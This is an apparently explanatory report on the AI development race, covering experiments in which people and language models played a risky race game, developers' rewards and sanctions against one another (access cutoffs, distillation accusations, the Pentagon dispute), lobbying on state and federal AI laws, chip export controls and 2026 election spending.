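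The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each extra step they were ahead. This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. Players who had just been unsafe didn't become more careful when they were ahead. The researchers looked for all these patterns after finding nothing in their planned comparisons. The patterns are also correlations, because each player's earlier moves influence what the opponent does.

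The evolutionary model predicts a much sharper change than human players showed. With its usual settings, it predicts that nearly all moves will be unsafe at 10 and 60 per cent and almost none at 90 per cent. Its predictions come close to the human results only if payoffs have little influence on what players copy, so the match is weak support for the idea that successful behaviour spreads.

Players could respond to an unsafe move only by being safe or unsafe themselves, so the experiment didn't test the punishments and rewards in Han and colleagues' model. The best evidence on punishment comes from other games. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,100 people who decided how much to contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group. Across 360 versions of the game, whether punishment helped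 depended on the combination of the game's features. For example, how much a longer game improved the effect of punishment depended on whether the players could communicate. A finding from one such game may therefore not apply to a race between companies.

The race experiment shows that ordinary people often match a rival's unsafe conduct, even when the danger to themselves is high, but it can't show how often a company would. A board that could lose billions may think harder than someone playing for a few pounds, but it also answers to investors who may punish it for falling behind. The players knew the exact payoffs and saw every move, while developers don't know how large the danger is or much about what their rivals are doing. A player who stayed behind also faced no risk of disaster, whereas an accident at one AI company could harm its competitors and everyone else.

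### How language models played it

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with the records of the 340 people. Each model played against copies of itself. The middle column of the table shows how often each model was unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column shows how much a statistical model, given five pieces of information, relied on the opponent's last move to predict the player's next move.

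| Player | Unsafe moves | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its moves had little to do with what its opponent had just done. Claude Opus 5's moves were linked to its opponent's last move almost as strongly as people's were, but mostly because it was playing a copy of itself and both responded to the level of risk. Both were unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and on almost none when it was 90 per cent.

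People also varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play, all of which occurred among people. The records from Claude Opus 5 showed only two of these patterns, and 95 per cent of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. A simulated race between copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety in how people play.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16 per cent of moves with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. These figures don't show the steady rise in unsafe conduct that the evolutionary model might suggest, but they are a poor test of that model because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

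A model may also choose moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its share of unsafe moves from 52 to 61 per cent. The story around the game affected its choices when one of two letters stood for "safe", but not when the other did. The seven newer models may understand the game much better, but their moves alone don't prove it.

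The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect when Pham and colleagues gave models different personalities. Telling a model that it represented a very risk-seeking executive, instead of a very cautious one, raised its share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played. The models had no money or business to lose, so their choices are weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure. They are more relevant to a company that asks a model for advice on strategy, because the answer may depend heavily on how the company describes itself.

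## What rewards and sanctions do developers actually use?

In Han and colleagues' models, companies reward only careful rivals and punish only careless ones. Real developers often help and hurt one another, but mostly for commercial reasons that don't depend on how careful the other developer is, so they don't encourage care. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer with a careful rival gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If the rival imposes a penalty of 3 only for racing, the developer gets 2 by racing, and care becomes the better choice. If the rival imposes the same penalty whatever the developer does, because the two are competitors, racing leaves the developer with 2 and care with 0, so it still races.

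A sanction is a penalty that one party imposes on another in response to its conduct. It encourages care only if the target could have avoided it by being more careful. A developer that gives up income to punish carelessness also shows that it takes the matter seriously. A complaint is weaker evidence of this because anyone can post one.

| Action | Cost to whoever takes it | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|
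| Publishing safety research and tools | Staff time and some know-how | None, since everyone can use them |
| Supplying chips or computing power | None, since the supplier earns money | Commercial interest |
| Praising a rival | Almost nothing | Sometimes the rival's safety conduct |
| Cutting off access to models | Lost sales | Competition, or who owns the customer |
| Blocking companies that copy a model | Detection work, and obstacles for honest customers | Copying |
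| Suing | Legal fees and management time | Business disputes and broken agreements |
| Criticising a rival | Almost nothing | Competition or safety conduct |
| Resigning in protest | Pay and shares, for the employee | Often safety conduct |

### Help that goes to everyone

In October 2023, members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Two years later, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automatically tests models for misbehaviour, as free software. Careless developers can use such research and tools as freely as careful ones, so they don't reward care. But they make safety work cheaper, which may be enough to persuade a developer that would otherwise skip it to save money.

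Supply deals can be worth far more. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, agreed in October 2025 to supply it with up to a million AI chips. In 2026, Anthropic made a computing deal with SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Anthropic announced that deal alongside higher usage limits for its customers. Each supplier earns money by making a competitor faster, and would have reason to do so even if it didn't value Anthropic's safety work.

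### Recruits and resignations

Amodei's Race to the Top relies on rewarding responsible conduct. A company known for a responsible practice can attract recruits its rivals wanted. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of such a practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions.

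Amodei names no practice, recruit or rival in this account, so outsiders can't check it. He reports only that rivals become "much more interested" in a practice, and a company can show interest by advertising it without adopting it. If some recruits praise a practice only to get hired, as Mowshowitz suspects, the reward could be more effective for a while, because rivals respond to what they hear. But rivals would probably lose interest if adopting the practice didn't help them hire.

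Independent figures are consistent with Amodei's account but do not confirm it. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Anthropic still employed 80 per cent of its recruits after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. But Anthropic was also growing quickly, and its shares were rising in value, which attracts people who have no interest in safety.

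Some people who move give safety as their reason. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and 11 days after Leike's public criticism the company announced a board committee on safety. But it also disbanded Leike's team. The resignation gained Anthropic an expert and embarrassed OpenAI, though Leike rather than Anthropic imposed that sanction.

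### Cutting off access

Anthropic has used its control over Claude against competitors several times. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying the coding company Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

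Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reports that Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity and quickly found other suppliers for the older Claude models. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Anthropic restored access in July because a different company had bought Windsurf, not because Windsurf had become more careful.

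Around the end of July 2025, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, for a commercial reason. It said that OpenAI's staff had used Claude's coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic let OpenAI keep access for safety evaluations, and the two companies published their tests of each other's models that August.

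Anthropic's next restriction cost it much more. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if they are more than half owned by firms from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it, such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to improve their own models. OpenAI had already blocked access from within China in 2024, but Anthropic's rule also covered Chinese-owned companies abroad. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls Anthropic's rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, despite OpenAI's earlier block.

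In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic "several hundred million dollars in revenue". Anthropic probably wouldn't have given up so much if it had no concern about how China uses AI. But the cutoff depends on ownership, so a Chinese developer can't regain access by testing its models better.

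### Action against copying

Some companies barred from using Claude found ways around the restriction. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms forbid competitors from distilling them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

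Anthropic gave a safety reason as well as a commercial one. It argued that copied models probably won't keep the safeguards that stop people from using the originals to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If so, copying is itself careless. But Anthropic's terms would also forbid a competitor with excellent safeguards from copying Claude, so a developer can't avoid this sanction just by being careful.

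OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about model copying through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The three could agree on this easily because each loses when someone copies its models. A joint sanction on carelessness would be harder to arrange, since any of the three might become its target.

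The accusations and blocked accounts didn't stop the copying. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the total it had reported in February (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). Better detection may explain part of the increase. In September, seven months after Anthropic named Moonshot, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

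Experts disagree about how much copying models through distillation helps Chinese developers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said in April that public information doesn't show how much it contributes to Chinese progress. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) calls it unlikely to be the main factor, because distillation can replace only some stages of training and Chinese researchers also innovate. A joint advisory in September from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), took a much stronger position. It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies may have had secret evidence, but the number of exchanges alone can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how much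 the copying improved the companies' models.

If copying does help rivals catch up, blocking it protects the leader's lead, which makes the leader more careful in the 2013 race model. But Toner warns that stricter controls can block legitimate customers, and that companies shouldn't use protecting trade secrets as an excuse to withhold test results or their reasons for thinking a model is safe.

Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told researchers not to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Neither Anthropic's February accusation nor the security agencies' list includes ByteDance, but its restraint didn't exempt it from Anthropic's ownership rule.

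### Lawsuits and public criticism

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, saying Musk was trying to slow it down for his own advantage. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. Musk had challenged that plan in court, but OpenAI attributed its decision to discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Neither Musk's suit nor xAI's set a penalty for careless development.

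Public criticism comes closest to a sanction for carelessness. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety testing. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. In August, xAI published a document describing Grok 4's safety tests. The critics had objected to a specific omission, which xAI could fix without becoming a weaker competitor.

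The critics may not have caused the change. xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI after the release but before it published the document, so it had other reasons to publish. Barak and Marks also spoke as individuals and gave up very little by doing so. There is still no well-documented case of a frontier developer accepting a substantial loss to punish a rival for careless development.

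### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, Anthropic accepted a large risk to keep two limits on how the US military could use Claude, and the government punished it for doing so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

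| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts |
| February 23 | xAI accepts "all lawful uses" for classified systems |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to agree |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Claude; Hegseth declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and bars military contractors from doing business with it; OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal |
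| March 2 | OpenAI and the Pentagon add limits on surveillance to their agreement |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the formal designation |

Amodei argued in his February statement that AI could assemble legally purchased records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (DW). The dispute was therefore partly over who should set the limits. In an internal memo, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the company had become hostile in the press.

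Competitors weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth pointed out that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* reports that xAI had reached its agreement the day before the meeting. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deal came hours after Hegseth's announcement.

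OpenAI nevertheless gave Anthropic some support. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company, to try to settle with Anthropic and not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's original contract.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's agreement |
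|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws"; since March 2, this explicitly covers purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct weapons independently where law or policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | By contract only, since Anthropic can't see or control how the military uses Claude | OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud, with cleared staff involved |

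OpenAI's argument about enforcement was reasonable, because the Pentagon could have broken Anthropic's limits without Anthropic knowing. But Anthropic's limits were stricter as written, since they didn't depend on what the law required. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes early doubts about whether OpenAI's safeguards were real, given that Hegseth had refused to concede the same points to Anthropic. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and apologised for its tone after it leaked.

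The public reaction seems to have affected OpenAI. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and the market researcher Sensor Tower found that removals of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled from February 27 to February 28. On March 2, OpenAI announced the extra wording on purchased data, which addressed the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. Altman admitted that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". This episode is better evidence than Amodei's account of recruitment that reputation can change a developer's conduct, because the date, the criticism and the change are all public. However, it concerned how a model is used, not how quickly or carefully it is developed.

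Employees at rival companies did more to support Anthropic than their employers did. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. In March, more than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the company's Pentagon contract. None of this led OpenAI to give up the contract.

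Anthropic's refusal is a stronger costly signal than OpenAI's postponed share offering. A company that wanted only to look responsible would probably not have risked losing its federal customers and every business partner that worked with the military. Anthropic later gained users and raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, but it couldn't have counted on either when it refused. However, on February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic revised its safety policy and replaced its promise to pause training with a weaker one. A rival could reasonably believe that Anthropic would accept losses to keep limits on surveillance and weapons, and still doubt that it would slow down.

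The designation made restraint look riskier to other developers. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, out of "a desire to make a public example" of it. She found no evidence that Anthropic could alter Claude once the military had installed it, and noted that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a contract.

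On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result from the first court on a parallel designation, upholding it by two votes to one. The court found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The dissenting judge objected that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covered.

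Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

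## Does lobbying restrain the race or tilt it?

A government can change what every developer gains by racing, and developers lobby to influence how it does so. Their lobbying may lead to a common rule that lets them all slow down together. It may also lead to a rule that burdens a lobbying developer's competitors more than the developer itself, or prevent any rule from passing.

A rule that binds every developer can solve the prisoner's dilemma. If a law fined any developer 3 for racing, each would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. Both would then earn 3, instead of the 1 they each earn when both race without the law. A developer can sincerely ask for the law and keep racing until it passes, because being careful alone would leave it with nothing. So a company may want the law it asks for even if it declines David Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government.

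Each developer gains 2 from this law whether or not it lobbied, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to the other. A developer has more reason to lobby for a rule that hurts its competitors, because it keeps the benefit for itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a large firm earns a profit of 10, a small one earns 0.5, and a new safety law requires audits and paperwork that cost each firm 1.

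| | No law | Law applies to every firm | Law exempts small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large firm's profit** | 10 | 9, plus whatever the small firm's customers bring | 9 |
| **Small firm's profit** | 0.5 | −0.5, so it closes | 0.5 |

If the small firm's customers are worth 1.5 to the large firm, the large firm ends up with 10.5, so it gains from a law that seems to burden it. The audits may still make AI safer.

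A developer may also lobby against any rule because it expects to win the race or thinks the danger is small. In a Deadlock, where both developers earn more by racing, neither has a selfish reason to want a common limit.

### Why firms might want limits on themselves

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster but delays the AGI's arrival.

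In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors note that competition also weakened safety in earlier race models. Their model adds the effect of market structure. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but firms still race.

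To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the winner gains 100 if all goes well, and every firm loses 300 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

| Chance of disaster | Firm's expected payoff if it wins | Firm's expected payoff if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 − 60 = 20 | −60 |
| 25% | 75 − 75 = 0 | −75 |
| 30% | 70 − 90 = −20 | −90 |

If the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, even the winner expects a loss, but a firm that lets its rival win expects to lose 70 more. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a disaster would also hurt firms outside the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

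Such firms could all gain from a rule that slowed every one of them. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. In this model, a credible promise by one firm to be more careful also helps, because its rivals respond by slowing down, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would exploit the promise.

Limits on resources such as computing power can backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it also makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its work on capability. A limit on computing power in a market of a few firms would therefore delay AGI but could raise the chance of disaster when it arrived.

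Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A large developer might ask for the same policy only to protect its profits. If the small firm in the first example was also racing for AGI, the law that closed it would both raise a rival's costs and reduce the danger. The model gives no simple way to tell restraint from self-interest. It also doesn't show whether a limit on computing power would help, given the number of frontier developers today.

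### State laws and federal pre-emption

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued in August that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic had asked in July for changes, including less state power to act before any harm occurred. Lawmakers made many of these changes, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

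Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is closer to the last column of the first table than to the middle one. Anthropic endorsed the law three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

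New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic said then that the company had no official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and that its fines were a risk to smaller companies. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, replied that it covered only the largest developers. The AI Alliance, a trade group whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei lists RAISE, SB 53 and an Illinois law among those Anthropic helped to pass, but doesn't mention Clark's objections to RAISE.

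Many companies would prefer that Congress override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the 781 AI bills it had counted in the states that year, and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for pre-emption. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei opposed it as "too blunt an instrument" and proposed a national transparency standard instead. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

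Pre-emption could restrain the race if Congress replaced the state laws with a strong national rule, because every American developer would then face the same limits. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, pre-emption would only prevent regulation.

| Developer | What it said in public | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models | In 2022, that Europe not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default; in 2024, no SB 1047; in 2025, relief from state laws |
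| Anthropic | AI may cause catastrophes, and governments should require transparency | In 2024, weaker enforcement in SB 1047; in 2025, transparency laws; in 2026, mandatory testing |
| Google | Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI needs regulation | In 2024, no SB 1047; in 2025, pre-emption |
| Meta | Publishing model weights is good for the world and makes AI safer | In 2024, no SB 1047; through the AI Alliance, no RAISE Act |
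| xAI | Musk said he had supported AI regulation for over 20 years | In 2024, Musk backed SB 1047; in December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data |

OpenAI has the widest gap between its public position and its lobbying. *Time* obtained the paper that the company had sent European officials in 2022, and published it a month after Altman's testimony. Part of the gap later closed because Altman changed his public position, telling the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". A company could also have good reasons to oppose a particular bill while supporting regulation in general. Amodei, for example, says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. But if a company supports regulation only in general, its rivals have no reason to expect a rule that will bind everyone.

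### Chips

Companies disagree about export controls depending on what they sell. Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to China. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if those developers have fewer chips. In April 2025, Anthropic called for tighter controls and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales".

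Nvidia has had more success with the Trump administration. In April 2025, the government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The government agreed in July to allow sales again, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. By late January 2026, China had reportedly let three companies buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. The newsletter adds that a bill giving Congress more control over such sales, the AI Overwatch Act, had stalled because the administration opposed it. In June, Amodei called that bill and another, MATCH, a good first step.

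Export controls on chips raise costs for Anthropic's Chinese rivals without slowing Anthropic. They could still help restrain the race, because a longer American lead would give American developers more time to spend on safety. This is why Amodei combines export controls with limits on domestic development. Export controls alone don't make developers use that time for safety.

### Money in Washington

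| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $13 million | Down 15% from the first quarter to the second |
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly three times as much as a year before |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly twice as much as a year before |

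These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, except Meta's total, which is calculated from the quarterly numbers in Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Trade associations add to the companies' own spending. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports about $20 million in spending by 11 technology companies and their associations between January and March.

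Spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's company figures add up to only $4.4 million, possibly because POGO also counted filings by outside lobbying firms. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

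Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on, such as cybersecurity or copyright, but not which side it took, so they don't show whether it was supporting a common safety standard or trying to block one. Anthropic's lobbying spending is also too small to be a credible signal of its intentions. In the first half of 2026, it spent about a hundredth of the revenue that Amodei says the company gave up by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

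### The 2026 elections

Campaign money makes a developer's position easier to see. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections, took opposite sides on AI in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

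Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. The donation can still increase campaign spending, because it covers the nonprofit's other work and frees its remaining funds for campaigns.

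The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat an opponent without gaining an ally.

Leading the Future may have cared more about other lawmakers' reaction, like the punishers in Cimpeanu and Han's model who advertise their threats. Its threat also brought in money for the other side. One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, said he began giving because he feared the group would frighten politicians into silence (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Curi puts spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million.

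Leading the Future then avoided close contests, spending most of its roughly $10 million in the general election on safe seats. Sledge combined federal election records with independent ratings of each race, and found in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. Their largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

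A network's share of winning candidates is a poor measure of its influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, White (2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, yet it advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. Losses are weak evidence too. Many Republicans lost in November 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI, and anger about data centres made the industry's support a liability for some candidates. Counts of wins and losses also leave out lawmakers who quietly weaken a bill for fear of an expensive campaign against them.

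### What studies of influence have found

Researchers know more about how AI companies seek influence than about how much they get. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies as setting the agenda, meaning they influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The study collected opinions from a small group and didn't measure whether any law changed as a result of companies' influence.

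Research on other industries comes closer to measuring lobbying's effects. In 2016, the economist Karam Kang estimated how lobbying by energy companies affected the chance that Congress would adopt particular policies. Spending changed that chance very little, but the policies were worth so much that the companies still earned an average return of over 130 per cent. Even a small reduction in the chance that a costly AI law passes could therefore justify a lobbying budget many times larger than Anthropic's.

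There is also evidence that a rule can favour large companies without anyone intending it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg compared the outside technology suppliers that websites used before and after Europe began enforcing its privacy law in May 2018. A week later, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers, and the supplier market was 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google gaining share. A safety law could have a similar effect if customers trusted only the best-known developers to comply.

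### The race with China as an argument

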